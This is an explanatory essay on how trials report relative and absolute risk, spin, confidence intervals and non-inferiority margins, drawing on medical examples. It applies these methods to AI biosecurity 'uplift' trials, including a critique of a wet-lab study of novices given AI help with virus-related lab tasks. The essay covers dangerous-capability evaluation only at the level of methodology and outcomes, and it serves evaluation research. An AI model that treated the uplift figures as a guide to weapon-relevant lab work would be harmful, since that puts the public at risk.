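A British health warning from October 1995 is the best-known example of harm from reporting a relative risk. The government announced that seven brands of newer, "third-generation" contraceptive pill carried about twice the blood-clot risk of older pills. Officials advised the women taking them, around 1.5 million according to The Independent, to change brands. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer puts the absolute risk at about 1 in 7,000 on the older pills and 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones. If these are yearly risks, the newer pills would cause about 210 extra clots a year among 1.5 million women.

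Many women stopped taking the pill altogether. The Independent reported that a study for the Office for National Statistics suggested one in twenty pill users may have done so, and that the abortion rate rose from 14.5 per 1,000 women in October 1995 to 16 in June 1996. The BBC's *Abortions continue to rise* (1999) puts the number of abortions in England and Wales at 163,600 in 1995, 177,500 in 1996 and 179,700 in 1997. Pregnancy also carries about twice the clot risk of a third-generation pill, according to The Independent's *Health*, so women who stopped and became pregnant had increased their risk of the clots they were trying to avoid.

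The statistics office blamed the scare for the rise in abortions, but others disagreed at the time. The best evidence comes from *Health information and health outcomes* (Del Bono, Francesconi and Best, 2011), which used a regression discontinuity design, a method that looks for a sudden jump at a known date. It found that conceptions rose by more than 7%, abortions by more than 9% and births by 6–7% in the five months after the warning. Gradual changes in attitudes or behaviour could not easily explain such a jump. *YouTube and the implementation and discontinuation of the oral contraceptive pill* also cites reports of more unintended pregnancies and abortions in New Zealand and Norway.

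The number of extra abortions is less certain. In 1995 there were about 13,600 abortions a month, so a 9% rise lasting five months would mean roughly 6,000 more. The total rose by 13,900 from 1995 to 1996, but the warning could explain all of that only if its effect was larger or lasted longer. An early newspaper estimate, in Dobson's *Pill panic led to 3,000 abortions*, was much lower, but it was extrapolated from 52 women in Bristol.

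The warning very probably led to thousands of abortions, but there is little evidence that the relative format was responsible. Nobody compared women who were told that the risk had doubled with women who were told that it had risen from 1 to 2 in 7,000. The government also told women to change brands, which might have frightened them however the risk was expressed. A critical report by Ann Furedi, quoted in The Independent, said that health officials had "overreacted and panicked" and that only Britain, Germany and later Norway gave such advice.

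*Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths* cites studies since 1995 that found more clots with third-generation pills than with second-generation ones. The warning therefore seems to have described a real but small risk, although some accounts say that later research disproved it.

### Spin in reports of null results

A report can also mislead through spin, whether it gives relative or absolute figures. Spin is wording that makes a trial's result look stronger or weaker than its main analysis supports. In medicine, it usually appears when the primary outcome is not statistically significant and the authors emphasize something else, such as a secondary outcome or a subgroup that did better.

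In the first systematic study of spin, in 2010, Boutron and colleagues found misleading conclusions in more than half of the null-result trial reports they examined, according to *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*. Later surveys of single fields found similar or somewhat lower rates. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* covers 93 heart trials with null primary outcomes and found spin in the conclusions of 48% of the abstracts (95% confidence interval 38% to 58%) and in 11% of the titles. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for a blood cancer, usually optimistic language such as "encouraging" or "trend toward improvement". Deciding what counts as spin takes judgement, so small differences between these rates mean little.

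There is much less research on whether spin changes readers' minds. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* reviewed 35 reports and found only two that examined its effect on interpretation. In one, a randomised trial published in 2014, Boutron and colleagues took abstracts of cancer trials with null primary outcomes and rewrote them to remove the spin. Each of 300 clinicians with research experience in cancer then read one abstract, with or without spin, and rated it on scales from 0 to 10.

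Clinicians who read an abstract with spin rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher than those who read one without spin (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial as 0.59 points less rigorous, yet were 0.77 points more interested in reading the full article. The effect on perceived benefit was modest and could have been close to zero, but it appeared among readers who knew the subject and how to assess a trial. They seem to have noticed a problem with the abstracts without fully correcting for it.

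Most spin in medicine inflates effects, but a developer defending a release could treat a null result as proof that the model gives no uplift. Researchers made the same kind of error in five of the 71 myeloma trials, where they claimed without supporting evidence that two treatments were equivalent. *Deficient Reporting and Interpretation of Non-Inferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in HIV Patients* lists this reading of an inconclusive result as a form of spin. Boutron and colleagues' experiment tested only wording that made treatments look better, so it did not measure how strongly false reassurance affects readers.

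### When small numbers hide a severe outcome

Absolute figures can also mislead. An extra blood clot risk of 1 in 7,000 looks negligible to one woman, but a health service with 1.5 million women on the pill has to plan for about 210 more clots a year. Likewise, a gain of two percentage points in an uplift trial may look trivial even if the task is a step towards a weapon that could kill many people.

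Farmer and colleagues cite research in which people tend to overestimate very small risks, so it is not clear that readers generally ignore small probabilities. The format may also matter. In one experiment in the Making Numbers Meaningful review, people worried less about rare side effects when rates were given per 100 rather than per 1,000, but a second experiment found no such difference.

Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, assess several formats that make a single probability seem larger:

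- A chance written as "1 in X" seems larger than the same chance as a percentage or a rate per 100. The evidence is strong, with 16 of 22 findings showing the effect.
- A picture of only the people affected makes a probability seem larger than a picture that also shows everyone unaffected. Ancker and colleagues rate this evidence as strong too, but only half of the ten findings showed the effect.
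- A logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the risk by the same factor, made risks seem larger than numbers alone did in all three findings on perceived risk, and raised concern in both findings on concern. The evidence is strong. The scales also displayed familiar risks for comparison, so nobody can say which feature was responsible.
- Stories about people who suffered harm make the harm seem more likely. The evidence is moderate.

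Reports can also give the risk over a longer period, because a small yearly risk adds up over a lifetime. Ancker and colleagues found only one experiment on this. Participants judged a lifetime risk to be much larger than a ten-year risk, but the lifetime figure was in fact larger. *Narrative visualizations* (2025) tested ways of showing how the risks of a Thanksgiving gathering accumulate. Perceived risk rose in all four groups, but participants' average concern about their own plans was similar across the groups, at 40 to 44 on a scale of 0 to 100.

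These experiments measured how large a risk seemed to readers, not whether that impression was accurate. A format that keeps readers from dismissing a real danger may also make them panic over a trivial one. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker note that the "1 in X" format also makes it harder to see which of two probabilities is larger, which is a problem for uplift reports because their purpose is to compare two probabilities. For example, "1 in 100 without AI and 3 in 100 with it" is easier to compare than "1 in 100 without AI and 1 in 33 with it".

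Farmer and colleagues accept that a relative risk may sometimes communicate risk better, for instance when an outcome is severe but unlikely and the precaution is easy, as with a seatbelt. The same argument could justify telling policymakers that AI tripled the success rate on a dangerous task, at least where the safeguards are easy to put in place. It does not justify leaving out the success rates with and without AI. Akl and colleagues note that relative figures alone do not allow a fair comparison of benefits and harms, and under medicine's reporting rules, researchers should now give both relative and absolute figures.

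### From patients and doctors to policymakers

There seems to be no published experiment that gives people the result of an uplift trial, or any other estimate of AI risk, in relative and absolute formats and compares their reactions. The closest studies vary words or layout instead:

- *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes* (2026) compared ways of explaining the risks of using chatbots for health information, with and without an account of what causes them, and measured trust and confidence.
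- *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gave people briefing packets about AI risks that described the systems either in humanlike terms or in neutral ones.
- *RiskRAG* (2025) compared two kinds of risk report on AI models. In a preliminary study, the new kind scored 4.17 for explaining risks in an easily understood way, compared with 3.75 for standard documentation.

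Predictions about how policymakers will react therefore have to come from health research, which has hardly studied them. The Cochrane review looked for experiments on policymakers and found none, and *Making Numbers Meaningful* excluded professional audiences and topics other than health.

Agreement that the drug worked was 26 percentage points higher among doctors and 23 points higher among patients when the result was given in relative rather than absolute terms. Years of dealing with medical evidence therefore did little to reduce the effect. The similarity between the two groups is the best reason to expect that policymakers, such as civil servants and legislators, would react in the same way.

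The size of the effect could still be quite different. Patients decide about their own bodies, often from a single leaflet, whereas policymakers decide for a population and may have advisers, more time and rival interpretations of the same trial. The health experiments mostly describe treatments that reduce a familiar risk, while uplift trials describe an increase in an unfamiliar ability. Farmer and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to increases or to subjects outside health.

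Uplift results also tend to have wide confidence intervals, but none of the 101 studies that Benda and colleagues reviewed tested how people interpret the uncertainty around a difference. The experiments that Ancker and colleagues reviewed had mixed results on whether showing the uncertainty around a single probability makes a risk seem larger. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, found that stating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Researchers therefore have little reason to fear that reporting an interval will make readers trust them less.

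In one experiment in the review by Benda and colleagues, members of the public saw bar charts of differences in health risks between social groups, shown as either risk ratios or absolute differences, and gave their views on policies to reduce the gaps. The ratios had more influence on how effective people felt the policies would be, but made no consistent difference to whether people supported them.

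## What medical reporting rules require, including for null results

Medical journals have dealt with misleading effect sizes mainly by agreeing on what a trial report must contain. Their main checklist is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which dates from 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 2010 version with a 30-item list after a survey of 317 statisticians, trial investigators, editors and others. A related checklist, SPIRIT, covers the plans researchers write before a trial, and PRISMA covers reviews that combine several studies.

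### What a finished trial has to report

Under item 26 of CONSORT, researchers should report the number of people analysed in each group, each group's result, and the estimated effect with its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval, for every primary and secondary outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, they should report both the relative and the absolute effect.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives a model example from a trial of early versus delayed treatment in newborn babies. Of 1,344 babies treated early, 31.9% died or still needed oxygen at their original due date, compared with 38.2% of 1,346 treated later. The risk ratio was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93) and the risk difference was −6.3 percentage points (−9.9 to −2.7). Because the outcome was common, this modest-looking ratio meant about six fewer bad outcomes per hundred babies.

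The confidence interval has to be for the comparison between the groups. A common error is to report a separate interval for each group, which leads readers to check whether the two overlap. In the invented trial with 10 and 20 successes per hundred, the control group's interval runs from about 5.5% to 17.4% and the AI group's from about 13.3% to 28.9%. These intervals overlap, even though the interval for the difference between the groups just excludes zero.

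Few published trials follow the rule on giving both effects. Reviews have found that only 8% to 20% do, according to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* found 8% when it also required an interval for each effect. It suggests that journals should either enforce the rule or relax it, since each group's event rate plus one effect estimate arguably gives readers the same information. That argument is nearly right for a simple uplift trial. Anyone with the four counts (successes and participants in each group) can calculate all three measures and their intervals, so the counts are what a report most needs to include.

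Journals that endorse CONSORT publish fuller trial reports. Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 16,604 trials in which endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 checklist items, although these journals may have been more careful even before they endorsed CONSORT. Many uplift results appear in AI developers' own documents, where no editor enforces a checklist.

### Fixing the question in advance

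*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* asks researchers to define each outcome before the trial by stating what they will measure and when, what form the result will take for each participant, and how they will summarise it for each group. An uplift protocol might specify the share of each group that completes a named laboratory procedure within four weeks. Without such a definition, researchers can choose the most convenient version afterwards. When published primary outcomes differ from the planned ones, the changes tend to favour statistically significant results.

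The protocol should also state the success rates the researchers assumed and the target difference, which is the gap between groups that the trial is large enough to detect. A reader needs these to judge whether the trial could have found an effect that matters. In two samples of protocols from 2016, 99% gave a sample size, but only 57% in one sample and 78% in the other gave the assumed outcome values. Researchers also tend to assume too large a difference, which leaves the trial too small.

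Under ICH E9(R1), an international guideline on trial statistics, researchers should define exactly which effect a trial estimates, because a well-defined outcome can still leave this unclear. This definition, called an estimand, has five parts: the population, the treatments compared, the outcome for each participant, the summary measure (such as a risk ratio), and a rule for handling intercurrent events. Intercurrent events happen after randomisation and affect the outcome or its meaning, such as when a patient stops taking the drug. In an uplift trial, a participant given access to the model might never open it, or a control participant might use a chatbot at home.

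Suppose that in the invented trial 80 of the 100 people with access used the model, and so did 10 of the 100 controls. Comparing the groups as assigned gives the effect of offering access, 10 percentage points. The effect of using the model, among people who use it only if they have access, is larger:

10 / (0.80 − 0.10) = 14.3 percentage points

Estimating the effect of using AI, rather than of having access to it, assumes that access changes results only through use, and that nobody uses AI just because the researchers withheld it. Drug trials usually compare patients by the group they were assigned to, so patients who don't take the drug dilute the measured benefit. Understating a benefit is a cautious error, but when the effect is a harm, the same dilution makes the result look too reassuring.

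### Converting ratios for readers

PRISMA item 12, explained in EQUATOR Network's *Effect measures*, requires reviewers to name the effect measure they used. They should also state and justify any threshold they used to interpret the size of the effect, such as the smallest difference that matters. If they converted a ratio into an absolute effect, they should explain how, because the result depends on the baseline they assumed.

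GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, builds this conversion into its summary of findings tables. As *How to present an informative summary of findings table for systematic reviews* describes, these tables show the relative effect beside the risk without the treatment and the risk with it. The usual method, which *The Benefits and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer in Adults* follows, applies the pooled relative effect to the comparison group's baseline risk. Applied to the invented trial's risk ratio of 2.0 (0.99 to 4.05), it gives:

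| Assumed baseline, per 1,000 people | Successes with AI, per 1,000 | Extra successes, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 (10 to 41) | 10 (0 to 31) |
| 100 | 200 (99 to 405) | 100 (−1 to 305) |
| 300 | 600 (296 to 1,216) | 300 (−4 to 916) |

The last row contains an impossible figure of 1,216 successes in 1,000 people. The middle row uses the trial's own baseline, but its upper limit is 305 extra successes, compared with 198 when the interval is calculated directly from the trial. The conversion treats the baseline as exactly known and counts only the uncertainty in the ratio. The report of a single trial should therefore give the observed risk difference and use the conversion only to illustrate other baselines.

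### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* quotes a comparison of two kinds of stomach-acid drug in 26,771 patients. By day 90, 18.3% of patients on one kind and 17.5% on the other had died in hospital (p = 0.054). The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 1.88 percentage points, so the data were compatible with almost two extra deaths per hundred patients on the first kind. A researcher who looked only at significance would miss this and conclude that the drugs did not differ.

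A non-significant result does not show that there is no effect, as the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland argued in a 1995 article, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* calls confidence intervals especially valuable for non-significant differences, because they often show that the trial has not ruled out an important effect. *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021* notes that neither a p-value nor the word "significant" directly shows how precise an estimate is.

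Three invented uplift trials show how little the p-value reveals:

| People per group | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | P-value | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Risk difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 6 | 6 | 1.0 | 1.00 (0.34 to 2.91) | 0 (−11.7 to 11.7) |
| 550 | 60 | 60 | 1.0 | 1.00 (0.71 to 1.40) | 0 (−3.7 to 3.7) |
| 5,000 | 500 | 575 | 0.02 | 1.15 (1.03 to 1.29) | 1.5 (0.3 to 2.7) |

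The trial with 55 people per group is the size of the median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed. It found no difference at all, but its data are compatible with AI nearly tripling the success rate. The trial with 550 per group has the same p-value but rules out an increase of more than 40%. The largest trial is the only one with a significant result, yet it is the most reassuring because it shows that the uplift is small.

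### Setting a margin and testing against it

In an ordinary trial, researchers assume that the treatment makes no difference and look for evidence against that assumption. To show that a treatment is not harmful, they must instead start by assuming that it is unacceptably harmful. Before collecting any data, they choose a margin, which is the largest difference they would accept. A non-inferiority trial succeeds if the confidence interval's bound on the harmful side stays within the margin. An equivalence trial succeeds if the whole interval lies within the margin in both directions.

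With a margin of five percentage points, the 55-per-group trial fails because its upper bound is 11.7 points. The other two trials pass, including the one that found a significant effect.

The method is routine in medicine. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the maker of the diabetes drug tirzepatide to market it for reducing heart risk after a trial showed it was non-inferior to another drug, dulaglutide (Patient Care Online, *FDA Expands Tirzepatide Label for Cardiovascular Risk Reduction in Type 2 Diabetes*, 2026).

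SPIRIT requires the margin to be in the protocol, because researchers who choose it after the trial can set it just above their upper bound. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* also warns that some reports claim equivalence only because an ordinary trial found no difference.

If the test is statistical significance, a developer that hopes to find no uplift also has a reason to run a small trial, because small trials seldom reach significance. If the trial must instead rule out uplift larger than a set margin, a small one will probably fail, so the developer has a reason to recruit more people. With a baseline success rate of 10% and no true uplift, a trial needs about 190 people per group for a 90% chance of ruling out a gain of ten percentage points, and about 760 per group for a gain of five.

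If control participants use AI, or participants with access ignore it, the measured effect shrinks and its upper bound falls too. The upper bound can then fall below the margin even when using AI helps by more than that, so the report has to state how much each group used AI.

### Ruling out heart risk in diabetes drugs

The closest medical model for ruling out uplift comes from drugs for type 2 diabetes. Developers used to win approval mainly by showing that a drug lowered blood sugar. Evidence then emerged that some of these drugs might harm the heart (FDA, 2018). In trials of muraglitazar, 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 patients not on it, a risk ratio of 2.23 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 4.66). In 2007 a meta-analysis linked another drug, rosiglitazone, to a 43% higher risk of heart attack.

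In December 2008 the regulator responded with new guidance for every new drug of this type, whether or not it had shown any sign of danger. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) told developers to estimate the risk ratio for major heart events and look at the upper bound of its 95% confidence interval:

| Upper bound of the risk ratio | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | Run a large additional safety trial before applying for approval |
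| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Apply, but generally run a further trial after approval to bring the bound below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Apply, generally with no further heart trial |

In the last two rows, the drug's overall benefits must also outweigh its risks. The guidance adds that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper bound below 1.8. The lower bound would then be about 1.25 or higher, which would be evidence of harm. So a developer has to consider the estimate as well as the upper bound.

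When the outcome is rare, the width of the interval depends on the number of events and hardly at all on the number of patients. With two equal groups and *d* events in total, the upper bound is roughly the risk ratio multiplied by e^(3.92/√*d*). The FDA compared the number of heart events available for three drugs in 2008 with the number in the large trials that followed. The table adds the upper bound that each number would give if the events had split evenly between equal groups:

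| Drug | Events in 2008 | Upper bound | Events in the later trial | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 40 | 1.86 | 1,222 | 1.12 |
| Liraglutide | 38 | 1.89 | 1,302 | 1.11 |
| Alogliptin | 18 | 2.52 | 621 | 1.17 |

With the 2008 data, an even split would have left all three drugs above 1.8. By the same formula, a trial of a harmless drug needs about 122 events for a 90% chance of getting below 1.8, and about 610 for 1.3. A later semaglutide trial aimed at the 1.8 bound, planned for at least 122 events, and enrolled 3,297 patients.

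By 2018 developers had completed eight of these trials. None found that the drug increased the risk of major heart events, and some found that it reduced the risk. In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), which drops the fixed bounds. The replacement instead calls for at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with the drug in late-stage trials, with minimum numbers of older patients and of patients with heart or kidney disease. The FDA still listed it as a draft in May 2026.

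The withdrawal was a judgement about when to demand such evidence. The agency's advisers wanted further trials only when a drug's own data showed signs of risk, and the draft still allows the agency to require enough events to exclude "a meaningful degree of risk" when a concern arises. The large trials had also found other problems, including more hospital admissions for heart failure with saxagliptin. The equivalent policy for uplift would reserve large trials for models with worrying results on cheaper tests.

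### When uplift is the harm

A developer that reports "no significant uplift" from a small trial is in the same position as a drug company with data on only 18 heart events. The result is weak reassurance. The most useful number for a safety decision is the upper bound on uplift, which is the largest uplift that the data leave reasonably possible.

Few uplift trials could meet the FDA's old standards. If 5% of novices succeed without AI and the model has no effect, researchers would need about 2,300 participants for a 90% chance of getting the upper confidence bound on the risk ratio below 1.8, and about 11,600 to get it below 1.3. One trial in a physical laboratory had 153 participants.

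Researchers can narrow the interval without recruiting thousands of people. The FDA told companies to enrol patients at higher risk, who have more heart attacks. Uplift researchers could similarly choose a task at which more people succeed without AI. They could also grade performance on a scale, since *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that yes-or-no outcomes reduce statistical power. Several teams could also run small trials with a common design and pool the results, as the 2008 guidance allowed. But results from an easier task may be less relevant to making a real weapon, a graded score needs its own margin, and pooled trials may have tested different models.

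Researchers who set a margin should also state it as both a ratio and a difference, based on the success rate they expect in the control group. A margin of five percentage points is strict if half the control group succeeds, but if only 1% succeeds, it would allow AI to multiply the success rate by six.

Quoting the upper bound alone would inflate the danger, so reports should give the estimate, both ends of the interval and the margin together.

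### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

One proposal is that uplift researchers adopt the clinical standards directly, using SPIRIT for protocols, CONSORT for results and the ICH guidelines for statistics and estimands. These would be a starting point until researchers write rules specific to uplift. The argument is that clinical and uplift trials both test technologies that can do serious harm and both produce evidence for policymakers, and that AI safety has no agreed standards of its own for randomised trials, though STREAM covers reports of chemical and biological evaluations. Adopting the clinical rules seems sensible for the items on effect sizes, which depend only on random assignment and arithmetic, but other parts of the comparison are weaker.

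Drug researchers can give the control group a placebo, an inert pill that looks like the real one. Misuse trials have no equivalent, because users would notice an inert chatbot, and a comparison with a weaker model would measure only what the stronger model adds to it. Participants therefore know whether they have AI help, and some of the measured uplift may come from greater confidence or effort. This matters less than it would in medicine, since a real attacker would also know that they had AI help and might be bolder for it.

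A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but an AI developer may replace its models several times in two years. In two of the diabetes trials, half the patients were followed for longer than that. A tight upper bound on one model's uplift doesn't limit the uplift from its successor, or from the same model with new tools or weaker safeguards. This makes CONSORT's requirements to give the trial's dates and describe what participants actually received more important than they are for drugs. An uplift report should name the exact model version, its safeguards and the tools that came with it.

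Medical researchers distinguish trials run under ideal conditions, with close supervision, from trials run under ordinary ones. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns that intensive efforts to make patients follow the treatment can inflate its benefits. In an uplift trial, however, training participants to use AI well may bring the results closer to the real danger, because a determined attacker will practise with the model, retry after refusals and switch to a better one.

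An average effect can also hide a large effect on the participants who matter most. If AI helps only the most skilled 5% of participants, raising their success rate by 40 percentage points, the average gain across the whole trial will be two points. Researchers can report results for skilled participants separately, but a significant result for them and a non-significant one for novices doesn't show that AI helps skilled participants more. To show that, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects, which usually takes many more participants than testing the overall effect.

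## Trials in a physical laboratory

Few uplift studies have had participants do laboratory work, and most of those were small pilots or brief. The exception is an eight-week trial with 153 novices, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the trial's three core tasks. Other analyses of the same trial suggest that AI raised success by about 40%, or saved novices six days.

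### How the trial worked

The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up task in pipetting and a final task in measuring RNA. Participants had a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked.

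The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August. The control group had search engines, videos and online textbooks, and the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including AI summaries in search results. Only four control participants reported using AI for the study, all of them occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Before randomisation, everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI.

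Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together before the assessment. The researchers wrote the analysis code before learning who had AI. They registered the primary outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before the trial began and the full analysis plan during the trial.

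The plan specified a one-sided test, which could show that AI helped novices but not that it made them worse. That is defensible in a safety trial, but the test is also more lenient than the usual two-sided one, because the p-value is about half as large when a result favours AI.

The researchers changed several criteria. On the second day they added an easier pipetting standard, because few participants were passing and nobody could move on without passing. They relaxed a partial criterion for cloning before anyone had submitted a sample. After the trial ended, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original target, because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They made these changes before they knew who had AI, so they could not have used them to favor either group.

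The last change still affects the interpretation of the results, because virus production is part of the primary outcome. In the AI group, fourteen people met the relaxed criterion, but only ten reached the task's milestone, which was supposed to be an intermediate stage. In the control group, nine met the criterion and ten reached the milestone. AI therefore appears to help with virus production by the relaxed criterion but not by the milestone.

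### One trial, many effect sizes

The table lists the main effect figures. "Planned" means the researchers specified the analysis before they knew who had AI, and "post hoc" means they devised it afterwards. The odds ratio in the third row comes from the four counts, and its interval is approximate.

| Outcome | Effect of AI | 95% interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, risk ratio | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Planned, primary |
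| All three core tasks, risk difference | −1.4 points | −9.9 to 6.9 | Planned, primary |
| All three core tasks, odds ratio | 0.78 | 0.20 to 3.02 | Calculated here |
| Cell culture, 68.8% v. 55.3% | +13.6 points | −1.8 to 28.1 | Planned, secondary |
| Cell culture among regular attenders, 79.7% v. 62.5% | +17.2 points | 1.5 to 31.8 | Planned, supporting |
| Mean time to success in cell culture | −6.0 days | −11.1 to −1.0 | Planned, exploratory |
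| Core tasks in a pooled model, risk ratio | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | Post hoc |
| A "typical" task in the same model, risk ratio | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | Post hoc |

The first three rows are based on nine successes among 153 people. If two more people with AI had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been 1.2 instead of 0.79.

### What forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before anyone knew them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. The median forecasts were that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% would with it, a gain of 15 percentage points or a risk ratio of 2.25.

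The trial's interval for the risk difference has an upper limit of 6.9 points, so it excludes a gain of 15 points. But the interval for the risk ratio has an upper limit of 2.62, so it does not exclude a 2.25-fold gain. A writer could cite a correct interval to support either the claim that the trial refuted the forecasts or the claim that it was consistent with them.

The reason is the low baseline. A risk ratio of 2.25 means a gain of 15 percentage points if 12% of people succeed without AI, but only five points, from 4% to 9%, if 4% do. The next table shows the average number of successes a trial of this size would produce under different assumptions.

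| Success rates without and with AI | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Successes without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% and 40.4% (assumed when planning the trial) | 2.15 | 21.6 points | 14 and 31 |
| 12% and 27% (median forecasts) | 2.25 | 15 points | 9 and 21 |
| 4% and 9% (invented) | 2.25 | 5 points | 3 and 7 |
| 6.6% and 5.2% (observed) | 0.79 | −1.4 points | 5 and 4 |

Five successes without AI are compatible with a true rate from 2.8% to 14.5%, so the forecast of 12% for the control group may have been right. Four successes with AI are compatible with 2.0% to 12.6%, well below the forecast of 27%. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed with AI, but they may have been right about how many times more likely AI would make success. True rates of 4% without AI and 9% with it, which have the same ratio as the forecasts, could plausibly have produced these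 results. The forecast ratio is a little artificial, since it divides one median by another, and individual forecasters may have had quite different ratios in mind.

The ranking of the forecasters also depends on the measure. Superforecasters expected success rates of 8% without AI and 16% with it, and virologists expected 30% and 40%. Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst, which is right for the success rates. But the virologists' expected risk ratio of 1.33 was closer to the observed 0.79 than the superforecasters' 2.0. The groups were small, and none of the reported differences between them was statistically significant.

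The low baseline also left the trial with little statistical power. With the rates assumed in planning, 75 people per group would have given it 90% power. Using the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues calculate a power of about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. These odds ratios correspond to success rates of 12.3% and 17.4% with AI. So the trial would probably have missed a near doubling of the success rate. Detecting a full doubling with 80% power would take about 250 people per group, even with a one-sided test.

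### Did AI help with cell culture?

The best evidence of uplift comes from cell culture, where 53 people with AI and 42 without it succeeded. Fisher's exact test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers had first registered a z-test, which would have given a significant p-value of about 0.04. They switched tests because so few people completed the core sequence, but that reason didn't apply to cell culture, where 95 people succeeded.

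A planned per-protocol analysis, which includes only people who followed the trial as intended, did reach significance (p = 0.025). It kept the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. But the AI group's lead was 11 successes in both analyses (53 to 42 among all participants, 51 to 40 among regular attenders). Most of the excluded participants had failed, so the per-protocol analysis spread the same lead over fewer people.

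Per-protocol results can be biased, because access to AI may affect who keeps attending. Here the groups lost 13 and 12 participants, so any bias is probably small. But a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05, and the researchers tested four tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that AI access "did improve cell culture performance", but "probably improved" would be closer to the evidence.

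The trial's planners assumed that AI would produce a gain of 5 percentage points in cell culture and 27 points in cloning. The trial instead found a gain of 13.6 points in cell culture and a loss of 2.8 points in cloning, though with wide intervals for both.

### What "six days saved" means

Hong and colleagues also report that the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, with a mean of 33.3 days compared with 39.3 days without AI. These figures are restricted mean times to success, which here means the average time people took within a 53-day period, counting anyone who never succeeded as having taken all 53 days.

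This difference depends on both speed and the success rate. Suppose everyone who succeeds does so on day 20 of a 50-day trial, and that 40% succeed without AI and 60% with it. The averages are then 38 days and 32 days, a difference of six days, even though the people who succeeded with AI were no faster than those who succeeded without it. Dividing the actual trial's difference of 6.0 days by its length of 53 days gives 0.11, which means that on an average day, the share of people who had already succeeded was about 11 percentage points higher in the AI group.

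The difference in median times is larger, at two weeks. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, and half of the control group by day 45. A press office could report either difference, but for the full core sequence, the AI group's restricted mean time was only 0.1 days longer than the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.3 days shorter to 1.5 days longer).

### Pooling the tasks

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts with a loose assumption about the size of the effect and updates it with the data. If the model and the starting assumption are right, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies within the model's 95% credible interval. The model accounts for differences in skill between participants. It also uses the results of each task to help estimate the effects in the others, so the good result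 in cell culture raises the estimates for tasks with few successes.

The effect on the core sequence then reverses, from a risk ratio of 0.79 in the raw counts to 1.32 in the model. Borrowing information in this way is reasonable if AI helps to a similar extent with every task. If it helps people grow cells but misleads them about DNA, an average over the tasks is a poor guide to whether they can complete all of them. For a hypothetical new task of the same kind, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.42 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

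The upper limit of that last estimate is 2.62, which happens to be the upper limit of the primary risk ratio too, so the two are easy to confuse. The last estimate applies to a single typical task in a model, whereas the primary risk ratio applies to three real tasks that a person had to complete.

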